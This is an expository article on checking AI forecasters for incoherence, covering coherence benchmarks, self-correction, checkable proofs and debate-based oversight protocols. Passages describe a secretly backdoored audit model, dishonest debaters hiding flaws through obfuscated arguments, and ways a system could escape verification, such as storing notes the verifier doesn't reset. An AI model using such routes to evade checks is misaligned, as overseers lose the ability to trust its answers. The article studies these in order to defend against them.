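When a random test finds no contradictions, the tester can still estimate an upper limit on how common they are. Fluri and colleagues also mirrored 400,000 positions from a database of real games, swapping White and Black, and no rating changed by more than 0.75. If we treat those positions as independent draws, larger changes occur in fewer than about 8 positions per million, with 95% confidence. This limit applies only to positions like those in the database.

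A guided search that finds nothing gives no such number. There may be no large contradictions, or the algorithm may have started in the wrong place and got stuck. Fluri and colleagues say little is known about when genetic algorithms reach the best solution, which is why they ran theirs more than once. They also warn that finding no failures doesn't mean there are none.

Software engineers face the same problem in fuzzing, where they feed a program huge numbers of generated inputs until one makes it crash. *STADS* (2018) treats each new behaviour of the program as a new species and estimates the chance that the next input will reveal one. One estimate is the number of species seen exactly once divided by the number of inputs tried. Lee and Böhme (2026), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, explain that the chance of discovering a new species is an upper limit on the remaining risk,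 which is the probability that the next input reveals a bug.

These estimates assume that every input comes from the same fixed distribution. A guided search breaks this assumption because each discovery changes which inputs it tries next. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* reports that estimates designed for random testing then greatly understate the remaining risk. An engineer who relies on them may stop a search that should have run orders of magnitude longer.

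A tester can sometimes search for failures and still estimate how often random prompts would cause them. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, looked for prompts that make a model produce extremely long or repetitive answers. They started with random prompts and kept those with the worst results, which set a minimum severity. Then they made small random changes to these prompts, kept only the changes that stayed above that minimum, and raised the minimum again. Multiplying the shares of prompts that passed each stage gives the probability that a random prompt reaches the final severity. If a tenth pass each of six stages, that probability is one in a million.

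The method needed as few as 200 evaluations and worked on ten open models as well as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But the probabilities are for an artificial set of random prompts, so they don't show how often real users would see the problem.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated rare risks by measuring how likely each test prompt was to produce a harmful answer, fitting a curve to the ten worst prompts, and extending it to a much larger number of prompts. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. The method assumes that the later prompts come from the same source as the test prompts.

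A tester could apply either method to coherence, using the size of a gap to measure severity. Both should work for something like the chess program, whose failures range from small to large. With the transformer, a first sample would almost certainly contain only gaps of zero, so the first method would have no worst cases to build on and the second no curve to extend.

### Early measurements of language models

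Researchers have measured incoherence in language models mainly with random or ready-made questions. In 2023, Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-4 for forecasts and counted a violation as strong if it exceeded 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. They found strong violations in 10.9% of checks that compared a statement with its negation, and in 58.8% of checks of Bayes' rule, which links P(A given B) to P(B given A). By repeating identical questions, they found that randomness accounted for less than a fifth of the strong violations they had found by rewording.

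When GPT-4 was also told to consider the opposite question before answering, strong violations in the negation checks fell to 2.9%. But strong violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3% when the same question was reworded, and they rose to 68.6% in the Bayes' rule checks.

In 2024, Paleka and colleagues introduced a measure that makes different kinds of check comparable. It is another version of a trader's guaranteed profit, this time in a market where each trade moves the price. If the model gives p to a statement and q to its negation, the profit is

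−2 log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

For answers of 0.5 and 0.6, the profit is about 0.01, the threshold chosen for a failed check. The sum of 0.89 and 0.01 is also off from 1 by 0.1, but the profit is about 0.06. Like the log-odds scale, the measure is stricter near 0 and 1.

On questions from prediction markets, OpenAI's o1-mini failed 58% of negation checks and 41% of product rule checks. At these rates, a tester would need only about half a dozen random checks to find a contradiction.

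Paleka and colleagues also compared the models' coherence with their accuracy, measured by the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome (1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't). Models that violated the product rule less tended to have better scores, with a correlation of 0.92 on questions from prediction markets and 0.71 on questions from news articles. For negation, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so on the news questions the models that did better on the negation checks were, if anything, less accurate. A model that answers 50% to everything passes every negation check, which may be why that check is a poor guide to accuracy.

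The correlations compare whole models. They help a tester decide which of several models to trust more, but they don't show whether a generally accurate model has one badly wrong answer.

### How coherent are current models?

Newer models do much better on simple checks. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most models were excellent at keeping the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes consistent, and at never rating a price as more likely to reach a higher threshold than a lower one. Potash found that models' probabilities for a complete set of possibilities nearly always added up to about 1.

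A model that does well on one consistency check can do badly on another. *OptimismBench* (2026) tested whether models give "A and B" a higher probability than A. Claude Opus 4.6 never did, and the worst of the five models did so in 10% of cases. But when the questions described increasing doses of something, all five models put the probabilities in the wrong order in 28% to 33% of cases.

*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models' internal estimates of whether statements are true, false or neither against four exact coherence conditions. No model met all four in more than about 0.2% of cases on any subject. Testers therefore have to decide how much inconsistency to accept, and it helps to know how much a model's answers vary when the same question is repeated. Li, He and Li measured this noise by asking Jev every question twice. The sum of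 its answers to a statement and its negation differed from 1 by 0.064 on average, about five times what noise alone would produce.

The way a tester gets the answers also matters. When Li, He and Li asked the language model Qwen3.8-27B to write down a probability, the average miss was 0.122. When they took the answers to the same questions from the probabilities that the model assigned internally to "yes" and "no" as its next word, the average miss was 0.293, and the model rejected both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs.

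Andrews and Sarkar found that more connections between questions exposed more incoherence. They asked GPT-OSS-120B about the next day's returns for pairs of stocks, first about each stock separately and then about both together. Adding the joint questions raised the guaranteed profit by about 0.24 cents per dollar staked. Asking the same number of questions with fewer connections between them exposed less incoherence, so the increase didn't come only from asking more questions.

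Averaging repeated answers made little difference, since 95% of answers were identical in all five attempts. Irrelevant remarks had a larger effect. For example, the model became less coherent when the person asking mentioned that their phone battery was at 70%.

The model's answers became almost perfectly coherent when Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions about a single stock into one prompt. Testers should therefore ask linked questions in separate sessions, as most users would, or they may miss contradictions that users will encounter.

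Training can also remove the contradictions that a test looks for. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) started with forecasts from GPT-5.1, which could search the news. The probabilities it gave to a statement and its negation should have added up to 100%. Their mean squared error was 0.047, equivalent to missing that total by about 22 percentage points. Yuan, Alur and colleagues then trained a smaller model to revise each forecast after reading the forecasts for a group of related questions and the reasoning behind them.

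On new questions, this reduced violations of three kinds of rule by 82–90% and improved the Brier score by 9.3%. Most of the gain in accuracy depended on the reasoning, since the score improved by only 2.7% without it. This is a better result than Paleka and colleagues got by correcting the probabilities alone. But Yuan and colleagues tested only the kinds of rule they had trained on, so their results don't show whether the forecasts became more consistent in other ways.

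In some current models, contradictions are concentrated in a few places, though far less so than in the blackout tree. DeepSeek V4-Pro was almost exactly coherent on most of Potash's questions and consistently wrong on a few. Its answers had gaps of more than 0.5 in log-odds in 16 of 130 checks, so a tester would need about 23 random checks for a 95% chance of finding one. GPT-6.1 Sol had such gaps in only 2 of 130 checks, so a tester would need about 190.

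Tests of this size can't detect contradictions that occur once in a million checks. They also leave out very small probabilities. Potash used only questions with true probabilities between 10% and 90%, and Jev reports whole percentages, so it can't express a probability as small as the blackout predictor's 1 in 52 million.

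## Can questions be designed so that a contradiction has nowhere to hide?

A tester can choose some mathematical questions so that any large flaw in the answers makes a fixed share of the checks fail, however many questions there are. A few random checks will then find the flaw. If a flaw is too small to find this way, the tester can still get the right answer without locating the wrong one. Questions about floods and blackouts lack the structure these results depend on, so only weaker versions of these methods apply to them.

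### Twenty switches and a lamp

One example uses a row of 20 switches, some of which are connected to a lamp that is initially off. Flipping a connected switch toggles the lamp, and flipping any other switch does nothing. A predictor answers questions such as "If someone flips switches 2, 5 and 11, will the lamp be on?" The tester can ask one question for each possible set of switches, which makes 2^20 (1,048,576) questions, the same as the number of routes in the blackout tree.

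Let f(x) be 1 if the predictor says that flipping the set x leaves the lamp on, and 0 if it says off. For two sets x and y, let x + y be the switches that belong to exactly one of them. Flipping x and then y has the same effect as flipping x + y, because any switch in both sets ends up where it started. Honest answers therefore satisfy

f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y),

if we count 1 + 1 as 0. Mathematicians call a function linear if it always obeys this rule. Each linear function here corresponds to one possible wiring of the lamp.

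Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld turned the rule into the linearity test. The tester picks x and y at random, asks about x, y and x + y, and checks whether the three answers fit the rule. O'Donnell (2012) shows in *Analysis of Boolean Functions* that if the test fails with probability ε, some linear function disagrees with at most a fraction ε of the answers. So if the best-fitting linear function disagrees with 10% of the answers, at least 10% of the possible checks must fail.

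With three switches, there are 8 questions and 64 ways to pick x and y, so we can count the failures by hand. Suppose that switches 1 and 2 are connected, and that the predictor's only wrong answer is that flipping all three switches leaves the lamp on. A check fails when that question comes up exactly once among its three questions. If it comes up twice, the errors cancel. The check fails for 18 of the 64 pairs, so an error in 12.5% of the answers makes 28% of the checks fail.

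The proof is short. Give each possible wiring a score, equal to the share of answers it gets right minus the share it gets wrong. The squares of the scores always add up to 1, and the probability of passing is

1/2 + 1/2 × (the sum of the cubes of the scores).

The sum of the cubes can't be larger than the largest score, so the pass rate can't be higher than the share of answers that the best wiring gets right. With three switches, the true wiring scores 3/4 and the other seven each score 1/4 or −1/4. The pass rate is 46/64, or about 72%, and the best wiring gets 87.5% of the answers right.

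According to *High Dimensional Expanders and Property Testing* (2013), the number of checks needed doesn't depend on the number of questions. By the sampling arithmetic used for the blackout tree, a tester who sees 299 checks pass can be 95% confident that a single wiring fits more than 99% of the answers, whether there are 20 switches or 200. In the blackout tree, the same 299 checks would show only that most junctions are sound, and one bad junction could still make the answer at the top wrong by a factor of five.

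A single lie is still hard to find, though. One wrong answer among the 1,048,576 breaks only about three checks in a million.

### Correcting an answer without finding the error

Suppose that the tester wants to know about one particular set x and worries that the predictor is lying about it. The tester picks a random set r, asks about x + r and r instead, and computes

f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r).

(For the lamp, subtracting is the same as adding.) Each of the two questions alone is about a completely random set, so a predictor that answers them in separate sessions can't detect that the tester is interested in x.

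If at most 1% of the answers are wrong, there is at most a 2% chance that either of these two is. The tester can repeat this with new random sets and take the majority result. The majority of five attempts is wrong at most about once in 13,000 times, and the majority of eleven at most about once in 37 million. In this procedure, called self-correction, the tester never asks about x directly, and so never learns whether the predictor would have answered that question falsely.

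*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares its defense to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see. It also gives the example of a program that adds numbers but is wrong on 15% of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u, has the program compute x + u and y − u, and then has it add the two results. The u cancels out, and if the user repeats this many times, the majority answer is almost certainly right.

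Self-correction can't help if the predictor answers every question as if the lamp were wired differently. Those answers are coherent, so the method returns the false wiring. But any two wirings give different answers for exactly half of all sets of flips, so the predictor would have to answer half of the questions falsely. Someone who had watched the lamp after ten random sets of flips would catch it 1,023 times out of 1,024. In the blackout tree, by contrast, a coherent predictor could hide the transformer with 21 false answers out of two million.

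### Proofs that fail all over

One false line can ruin an ordinary step-by-step proof even if every other line is correct. The PCP (probabilistically checkable proof) theorem, which Arora, Lund and colleagues proved in *Proof Verification and the Hardness of Approximation Problems*, shows that any true claim in NP has, besides its ordinary short proof, a proof in a format that avoids this weakness. A checker picks a few places in the proof at random and reads a fixed number of bits, however long the proof is. If the claim is true, a correct proof always passes. If the claim is false, the checker rejects any supposed proof at least half the time. Repeating the check makes a mistake as unlikely as the checker wants.

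In the survey *How NP Got a New Definition*, Arora explains why telling the writer to copy each line many times isn't enough. A dishonest writer could leave out the copies of the bad line or change them. The format has to guarantee that every possible text fails often when the claim is false, including texts by writers who ignore the instructions.

The lamp example shows how a format can do this. Suppose the predictor claims to know a wiring that explains 1,000 past records, each listing the switches someone flipped and whether the lamp came on. No wiring explains them all, and the predictor uses one that explains 999. A tester who checks one record at random has a one in 1,000 chance of finding the one that wiring doesn't explain.

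The tester can instead toss a coin for each record to decide whether to include it, then add the chosen records together. The total gives a combined set of switches and whether the lamp should be on after they are flipped. The tester then asks the predictor about that set. Each collection without the bad record can be paired with the same collection plus the bad record, and exactly one of the two gives a wrong total. Each check therefore detects the bad record half the time, and ten such checks all miss it only once in 1,024 times. The tester also needs the linearity test, to check that nearly all the predictor's answers come from one wiring, and self-correction, in case the predictor gives a false answer about the combined set.

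This example is easier than the problems the theorem covers, because a computer can check directly whether any wiring fits all the records. Its format is also very wasteful, using a million answers to describe 20 switches. Arora says a computer can rewrite any formal proof into a checkable one without making it much longer.

The guarantee depends on the text being fixed before the checker decides where to look. An AI system that changed its answers to suit each question could escape it. *On the works of Avi Wigderson* (2023) describes an older approach, in which the checker questions two provers who can't communicate, as police do with suspects who may be covering up a crime. A predictor that keeps no memory between queries already gives the checker something like a fixed text.

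### Do overlapping answers come from one whole?

A tester may want answers that cover more than a single yes-or-no question. For example, a predictor could describe one imagined blackout a few districts at a time, saying which of them lose power. In agreement testing, the tester checks whether these overlapping descriptions all come from a single map of the city by picking two that share some districts and comparing them on those districts.

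If every overlap matches, the pieces come from one map, as *Agreement tests on graphs and hypergraphs* (2017) notes. It is harder to say what follows if only most overlaps match. Dinur and Kaufman proved that, for certain well-connected families of groups, if two random overlapping pieces nearly always agree, one map matches almost all the pieces. *Boolean functions on high-dimensional expanders* (2018) restates their theorem.

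How the pieces are connected affects how easily a contradiction can be found. Suppose half of 1,000 pieces assume that the blackout began in the north and half that it began in the south. Two overlapping pieces clash if they make different assumptions. If the pieces overlap only in a line, each with the next, and the first 500 assume the north, just one of the 999 comparisons fails. If each piece instead overlaps with ten others chosen at random, there are 5,000 comparisons. In almost every such network, at least about 1,000 of these fail, whichever 500 pieces assume the north. Fourteen random comparisons would then have a 95% chance of finding a clash.

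Mathematicians call networks like this expanders. Dividing one into two large parts always cuts many links, so a large contradiction can't be confined to a few of them. Recent work such as *A Simple Sub-Polynomial Degree Coboundary Expander* (2026) studies agreement tests on sparser families of groups, which would suit a tester who can't ask about every group.

But these theorems are about definite answers. When the answers are probabilities, even perfect agreement doesn't guarantee coherence, as in the example of the gauges along the river. Dense connections don't fix this. In the example of the coach and the two teams, the tester could compare every group of three players and find perfect agreement, and the answers would still be incoherent.

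A tester could apply agreement tests by asking about a scenario so detailed that every honest probability is close to 0 or 1, but people mostly want forecasts about less certain things.

### What carries over to questions about the world?

Self-correction works for the lamp because the tester can disguise a question as two random ones. Nobody knows how to do that with "Will there be a city-wide blackout next year?" There is no way to add a random question to it and get another sensible question whose answer helps to answer the first.

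The tester could try to copy the lamp's format by asking whether an odd number of events on a list will happen, but this works badly when the events are uncertain. Suppose a list has 20 independent events, each with a 10% chance. The honest probability that an odd number of them happen is 49.4%. If the predictor lies about one event, giving it 1% instead of 10%, the consistent answer for the list becomes 49.3%. The lie of 9 percentage points shrinks to a shift of about 0.13 points in the answer for the list, which is the opposite of what the format is meant to do.

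Averages are more promising. If someone picks an event at random from a list of 100, the probability that it happens is the average of the 100 probabilities, whether or not the events are independent. The tester could ask for this probability with the blackout on the list and again without it, then calculate the probability of a blackout from the difference. But the blackout has a weight of only one hundredth in the average, so the calculation multiplies every error by about 100. If the average is 5% and the predictor's answers are typically off by 0.4 percentage points, the calculated probability of a blackout is typically off by more than 50 percentage points.

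Averaging over about 3,000 different lists could reduce this to one percentage point, provided the errors are independent and cancel out. Even then, the tester would learn nothing if the predictor calculated its averages from its own distorted figure for the blackout.

Paraphrases are easier to use than random questions, but they are a poor substitute. Goldwasser and colleagues explain the difference by comparing their method with randomized smoothing, which protects a model against small changes to an input by asking about many similar inputs. Someone who wants to corrupt the answer to one input can also corrupt the answers to all the similar ones, with hardly any effect on the model's overall accuracy. Rewordings of the blackout question are similar inputs in this sense. Taking the majority answer across them removes errors that depend on the wording, which were the larger part of GPT-6.1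 Sol's inconsistency in Potash's experiment, but it doesn't remove a distortion that affects every wording.

Related questions, such as whether there will be a blackout in March or in the northern districts, are a little further from the broad question and can expose a predictor that distorts only that one. But they all mention blackouts, so the predictor can recognise them, whereas x + r looks like any other set of switches.

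The special format also makes honest prediction harder. An honest predictor can answer a million questions about the lamp from the wiring alone, but for blackouts it would have to keep a huge number of artificial answers almost exactly consistent. If it were slightly noisy, it would fail many of the checks, and a tester who allowed for the noise would make it easier for a dishonest predictor to pass.

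Arora also says that the proof has to be in a formal system "since computers do not understand English". Language models have made that reason out of date, but the restriction still matters because a formal system has exact rules for what follows from what. There are no such rules for getting from an inspection report to the probability of a blackout.

### Self-correction for machine-learning models

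Goldwasser and colleagues apply self-correction to models that people buy from a company they don't trust. In their example, a tax office uses a model to decide which filings to audit. The model is right 90% of the time, but the company has secretly arranged for it to clear certain people. Testing may not reveal this. Cryptographic results show that efficient queries cannot distinguish some altered models from unaltered ones.

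They prove that a buyer can sometimes remove the effect of such changes without detecting them. The buyer can trust only the model's average accuracy, which a few random examples can confirm. The important assumption is that the right answers are close to a simple kind of function, such as a linear function or a polynomial.

In the linear case, the buyer picks two random inputs that lie on a straight line with the input of interest, asks the model about both, and extends the line through the two answers. The buyer repeats this many times and takes the median. The number of questions doesn't grow with the number of input features, but the error does. With 100 features, small inaccuracies in the model could become about 100 times as large. An improved version reduces this growth if the noise in the real data is harmless.

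Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that the approach could work on real systems, but tax fraud and blackouts are unlikely to follow such a simple formula.

A tester might not have to find the right equation by hand. *Learning Randomized Reductions* (2024) describes a tool called Bitween, which runs a program on random inputs and looks for equations that would allow self-correction. One version uses language models to suggest new kinds of questions to include in the equations. Bitween can only find such an equation if one exists for the program.

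### Can an AI system prove its answer?

In an interactive proof, a powerful but untrusted prover answers questions from a weaker verifier until the verifier accepts or rejects a claim. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) discusses "self-proving models", which learn to give an answer and prove it in this way. The verifier follows a fixed, hand-designed procedure. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) explains that such a model can't prove a false answer except by rare luck, but it may fail to prove some correct ones. It also needs a task for which researchers already have a proof system. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) adds that the classical theory assumes a verifier who carries out every check exactly, while people make mistakes.

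Tasks that depend on human judgment or the web pose a deeper problem, because the PCP theorem is false for computations that can consult a "black box" of this kind (*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*). Chen and colleagues give the intuition that if a result depends on a thousand human judgments and one wrong judgment would change it, the verifier has to check all thousand.

They avoid this problem by considering only robust computations, whose results stay the same when a small fraction of the judgments change. A false result then requires many false judgments, so random checks will find one. They suggest making a task robust by rewording questions, or by asking several people and taking the majority answer, though this works only if the answers don't share the same errors. The blackout forecast with the old transformer isn't robust, because changing one answer out of a million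 moves the total from 1% to 5%.

Chen and colleagues also have a method for computations that aren't robust. It requires the black box to be a low-degree polynomial, and the verifier needs to consult it only once. A computer can convert any database into this form, but someone has to do the conversion and give the verifier access to the result.

Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, found a cheaper method for robust computations. As in cross-examination, the verifier questions a saved copy of the AI system, here one saved once the system has worked out its proof. Restoring that copy before each question makes the answers work like a fixed text. (The guarantee fails if the system can store notes somewhere that the verifier doesn't reset.)

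They tested this on a task based on the digit experiment from the original debate paper. A classifier guessed the digit from each of up to 67 million six-pixel views of a picture, and the computation reported whether most of the guesses were a particular digit. The verifier needed to consult the classifier only about 76 times. In a typical case, changing the result would have required false answers for about 31% of the views, and the chance that 77 random checks would all miss them is about 1 in 2 trillion.

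This required the honest prover to do about 60 times as much work as the original computation. Guan and colleagues also chose pictures for which the majority was clear, and they point out that a verifier could estimate a simple majority without a prover by sampling about as many views. Their method is meant for computations that do more with the answers, but the experiment didn't include any.

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to separate solving a problem from making the solution checkable. It leaves the solver unchanged and trains a second model to translate the solver's solutions into a form that a verifier can check, without changing the answer. A tester might do the same for a predictor, but would have to make sure that the translator hadn't replaced the predictor's justification with a better one.

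Another option is to have the source of each judgment digitally sign it. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, prove that with such signatures, an AI system can efficiently prove the result of any computation, robust or not, that consults an outside source. The verifier has to trust the signer, and the proof relies on a standard cryptographic assumption. For the blackout, engineers could sign their inspection reports, including the one about the old transformer. People would also have to agree on a formula for turning those reports into a probability. The predictor could then prove that it had applied the formula to the signed reports.

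## Can a debate protocol make hidden flaws harmless?

New debate rules can stop a dishonest debater from benefiting from a flaw that neither side can find. One set of rules makes the debater write out the whole argument. Another lets the opponent answer with probabilities, so nobody has to identify the false step. Neither works for every true argument, and the second set's guarantee shrinks quickly as arguments get deeper.

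### Writing out the whole argument

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) have one debater write down every step of its reasoning. The opponent reads all of it and names one step as a mistake, and a person then checks only that step. The debaters' work grows roughly in proportion to the length of the argument, but the number of human judgments stays the same. If an AI system drafts a long legal contract, for example, a person might have to judge only a few sentences.

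Obfuscation doesn't help a dishonest debater here, because the opponent can go through the steps one by one instead of guessing which branch to follow. This assumes the opponent can predict how a person would judge each step.

Some steps are matters of opinion. Suppose a debater reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn leaves out one study because of a clear flaw in its methods. The rules require the debater to estimate how likely a person is to agree, perhaps 3/4. If the opponent disputes this estimate, the judge asks many people and compares the share who agree with 3/4.

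The number of people needed grows with the square of K, which measures how much small errors in these probabilities can change the final result. In the worst case, K is about as large as the number of steps, and the judge saves no work. The constants in the proof are also far from practical. Even with K = 1, the judge would have to collect about 20 million answers about the disputed step.

The main limitation is that a person must be able, in principle, to check the argument by reading all of it. Barnes and Christiano had found a similar limit for debaters with realistic computing power. An AI system might answer a question quickly with a rule of thumb learned from its training data, while an argument that a person could check might be as long as the training data.

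### A debate about probabilities

In prover-estimator debate, the prover answers the question and splits its answer into subclaims. The estimator says how probable the subclaims are and never has to find a false one. The prover then picks one subclaim to debate next, so nobody has to write out the whole argument. The prover earns points by correctly saying whether the estimator's probabilities are too high or too low.

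Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare the estimator to someone reviewing a large code change, who may not be able to find the bug but can often tell where bugs are likely and ask for more tests.

Suppose a debate under the revised rules of July 2026 is about whether more than half of 12 studies are sound and found that a drug works. In fact, 8 of the studies meet both conditions.

1. The prover says that the claim is true, and the estimator gives it a probability. A random draw turns that probability into a yes or a no, and the prover earns a small starting reward if the result matches its own answer.
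2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability is too low, too high or about right, and lists 12 subclaims, one for each study.
3. The estimator gives a probability for every possible combination of true and false subclaims.
4. These probabilities imply a new probability for the main claim. If it differs from the estimator's first answer in the direction that the prover named, the prover earns points in proportion to the gap. If the prover named the wrong direction, it loses the same amount.
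5. The prover picks one study. In a longer debate, it would now split the claim about that study, and steps 2 to 5 would repeat.
6. In the last round, a person decides whether the remaining claim is true. The prover again earns or loses the gap, this time between the estimator's probability and the truth.

The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. The stakes grow by a fixed factor at each stage, and 4 is a suitable factor here. The starting reward is then at most 1/16, the gap in step 4 has a weight of 1/4, and the gap in the human check has a weight of 1.

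If the prover is honest, an estimator that lies does worse than one that tells the truth. The table shows the prover's average earnings.

| What the estimator does | Start | Consistency check | Human check | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the truth throughout | 1/16 | 0 | 0 | 1/16 |
| Gives the main claim 0%, then tells the truth about the studies | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Gives the main claim 0%, then adjusts the studies to match | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

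In the last row, the estimator has to keep its answers about the studies consistent with 0%, so at least two of the eight good studies must fail in every combination it considers possible. Its best option is to spread the doubt evenly, which puts each good study at 75%. The prover picks any of them and says 75% is too low. A person finds the study sound, and the prover earns the missing 25%.

A copy of the prover that hasn't seen the rest of the debate provides the evidence for the human check. As in cross-examination, this keeps the prover from changing its evidence to suit the disputed claim.

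### What happens to an obfuscated argument?

Now suppose a dishonest prover splits a false claim into 10 subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither side can tell which. In the original debate game, the honest side would have to guess. The estimator can instead give each subclaim a 1/10 chance of being the false one. These answers are consistent with its starting answer that the main claim is false, so the prover gains nothing from the consistency check.

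The prover will almost certainly pick a true subclaim. With q subclaims, the estimator's probability for it is off by only 1/q. If the prover splits that subclaim in the same way, the estimator gives each new subclaim a 1/q² chance of being false. With 10 subclaims per split, the error is 0.1 after one split and 0.01 after two.

The prover can't count on earning even that 0.01. If it says that 99% is too low, it will be right in 99 debates out of 100 and earn 0.01 each time. In the remaining debate, it will have picked the false piece by accident, and it will lose 0.99 after the human check. Its average gain is therefore zero, whereas under the original rules it would have won 99 debates out of 100.

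### What did they prove?

The guarantee for an honest prover depends on stability, which limits how much an argument's conclusion can change when its subclaims are slightly uncertain. Suppose each subclaim is answered wrongly with probability at most ε. An argument is stable with parameter ρ if its conclusion is then wrong with probability at most ρε, for every ε and however the errors coincide.

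The drug example has a parameter of 4. Overturning the majority takes at least two errors among the eight good studies. If each study has a 5% chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong at most 20% of the time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues get the same figure whenever two-thirds of the studies support a drug. To remove the majority, a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the supporting ones, would have to be wrong.

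An argument that needs all of its q subclaims to be true has a parameter of q. The claim that rested on 50 papers out of 99 has a parameter of 50.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results for a debate with d levels of splitting.

- **Completeness.** Suppose the prover can correctly answer the main question and every subclaim, and its argument is stable with parameter ρ at every step. It can then earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever the estimator does and however much computing power the estimator has. If each condition holds for all but a fraction γ of questions, the result holds for all but 2γ of them.
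- **Soundness.** For any prover, there is an estimator that limits the prover's average earnings to (the share of questions it answers correctly) × 1/ρ^(d+1) + η. The estimator can make η as small as it likes by doing more computation.

An honest prover can therefore collect the full 1/ρ^(d+1), while a prover that answers half the questions wrongly can collect only about half of that. Soundness doesn't require stable arguments. If the only argument for a true answer is unstable, the prover can't earn enough with it, so the debate rejects a true answer instead of accepting a false one.

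The original 2025 theorem defined stability incorrectly. Its definition limited each subclaim's error given the answers to the others, while the corrected version limits only each subclaim's overall error. For example, if three studies support a drug and each has a 10% chance of being wrong regardless of whether the others are, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. If the errors may coincide, they could always occur in pairs, and the majority could be wrong 15% of the time.

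The correction makes stability harder to achieve. When Brown-Cohen and Irving announced the protocol in 2025, they described arguments in which 90% confidence in each subclaim would justify, say, 95% confidence in the conclusion. Under the corrected definition, no argument can guarantee this, because ρ is at least 1 whenever the subclaims affect the conclusion at all.

### Where do the estimator's probabilities come from?

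The one-in-ten case was easy because the ignorance was so symmetrical. To handle arguments in general, the proof uses outcome indistinguishability. In this setup, the prover sees a question, the estimator's probabilities, and a list of answers to the subclaims, which are either the true answers or a random draw from those probabilities. The probabilities are indistinguishable from the truth if no simple test that uses the prover's abilities can tell these two cases apart, on average over many questions, by more than a small margin δ. Such probabilities may still be wrong about any particular subclaim, but an observer like the prover might be unable to make better choices with the truth than with them.

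Brown-Cohen and colleagues construct such an estimator by correcting its mistakes one at a time. It begins by giving every combination of answers the same probability. If some test can tell its probabilities from the truth, they move the probabilities in the direction that the test indicates, then look for another test. They prove that this process ends after a limited number of corrections. The finished estimator repeats the corrections each time it gets a new question, so its size depends on how many there were. Ignoring a constant, the size is

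q × 2^(3q) × n × d² / η²,

where q is the number of subclaims at each step, n is the length of the question, and d and η are as before.

The factor 2^(3q) appears because the estimator must track every combination of true and false subclaims. Each extra subclaim multiplies the factor by eight. With 3 subclaims it is 512, but with the 12 studies in the drug example it is about 69 billion. The method is therefore practical, at best, for arguments that split into a few pieces at a time.

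A more serious obstacle is that checking whether a test succeeds requires knowing the true answers, which could take exponential computation. As Brown-Cohen and colleagues say, nobody can run the procedure. They have shown that a fairly small estimator exists, but ordinary training would have to find it some other way. The estimator also depends on the prover it faces, so they suggest updating it several times for each update to the prover. They report no experiments with the protocol.

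### How quickly does depth use up the margin?

Each level of splitting divides an honest prover's guaranteed reward by ρ. With ρ = 4 and three levels, the reward is 1/4⁴, or 1/256. Telling an honest prover from a dishonest one requires the estimator's leftover error η to be at most about that size. The estimator's size grows with 1/η², so setting η to 1/256 multiplies it by 256², or 65,536.

The table compares the drug example with an argument that rests on three studies that all agree, which has a parameter of 1.5.

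| Levels | Reward, ρ = 4 | Size factor 1/η² | Reward, ρ = 1.5 | Size factor 1/η² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/16 | 256 | about 1/2 | 5 |
| 3 | 1/256 | 65,536 | about 1/5 | 26 |
| 5 | 1/4,096 | 17 million | about 1/11 | 130 |
| 10 | 1/4.2 million | 18 trillion | about 1/86 | 7,500 |

These factors multiply the other resource requirements, including 2^(3q). They are upper limits from a proof, so a trained estimator might need much less. They still help identify promising arguments, because the margin is comfortable when an argument is shallow and each step has strong support, but shrinks to almost nothing when the argument is deep and the support is moderate.

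Training that rewards honesty on most questions is more demanding still. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that if η is ε/ρ^(d+1), the prover will answer more than 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly once training has settled. To get more than 95% right with ρ = 4 and three levels (d = 3), η has to be 1/25,600, which raises the size factor to about 655 million. The theorem also requires that all but one in 25,600 questions have a stable argument, and that the prover can answer the subclaims for all but one in 25,600.

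In Barnes and Christiano's logic tree, each claim splits into two that must both be true, so the parameter is only 2. But the tree has 20 levels, so an honest prover with an argument of that shape is assured of only about one part in 2.1 million. An estimator that accurate has a size factor of about 4.4 trillion.

### A simpler protocol and a limit that it shares

In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a protocol that handles the same kinds of argument without the estimator's probabilities. The first debater splits its claim into subclaims and says which are true. The opponent calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in those answers, using a measure equivalent to the stability parameter. If the sensitivity is above an agreed limit, the first debater loses immediately. Otherwise, the opponent picks a subclaim at random, giving more weight to those that matter more to the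 conclusion, and the debate continues from there.

Suppose the first debater says that 8 of the 12 drug studies hold up, when no more than 6 do. At least two of those eight claims must be false, so an opponent who knows nothing about the studies and picks one of the eight at random has at least a 1/4 chance of picking a false one. With three levels of such claims, random picks have at least a 1/64 chance of ending on a false claim, and 191 debates give a 95% chance of catching the lie. Checking every claim at the bottom level would take 1,728 human judgments.

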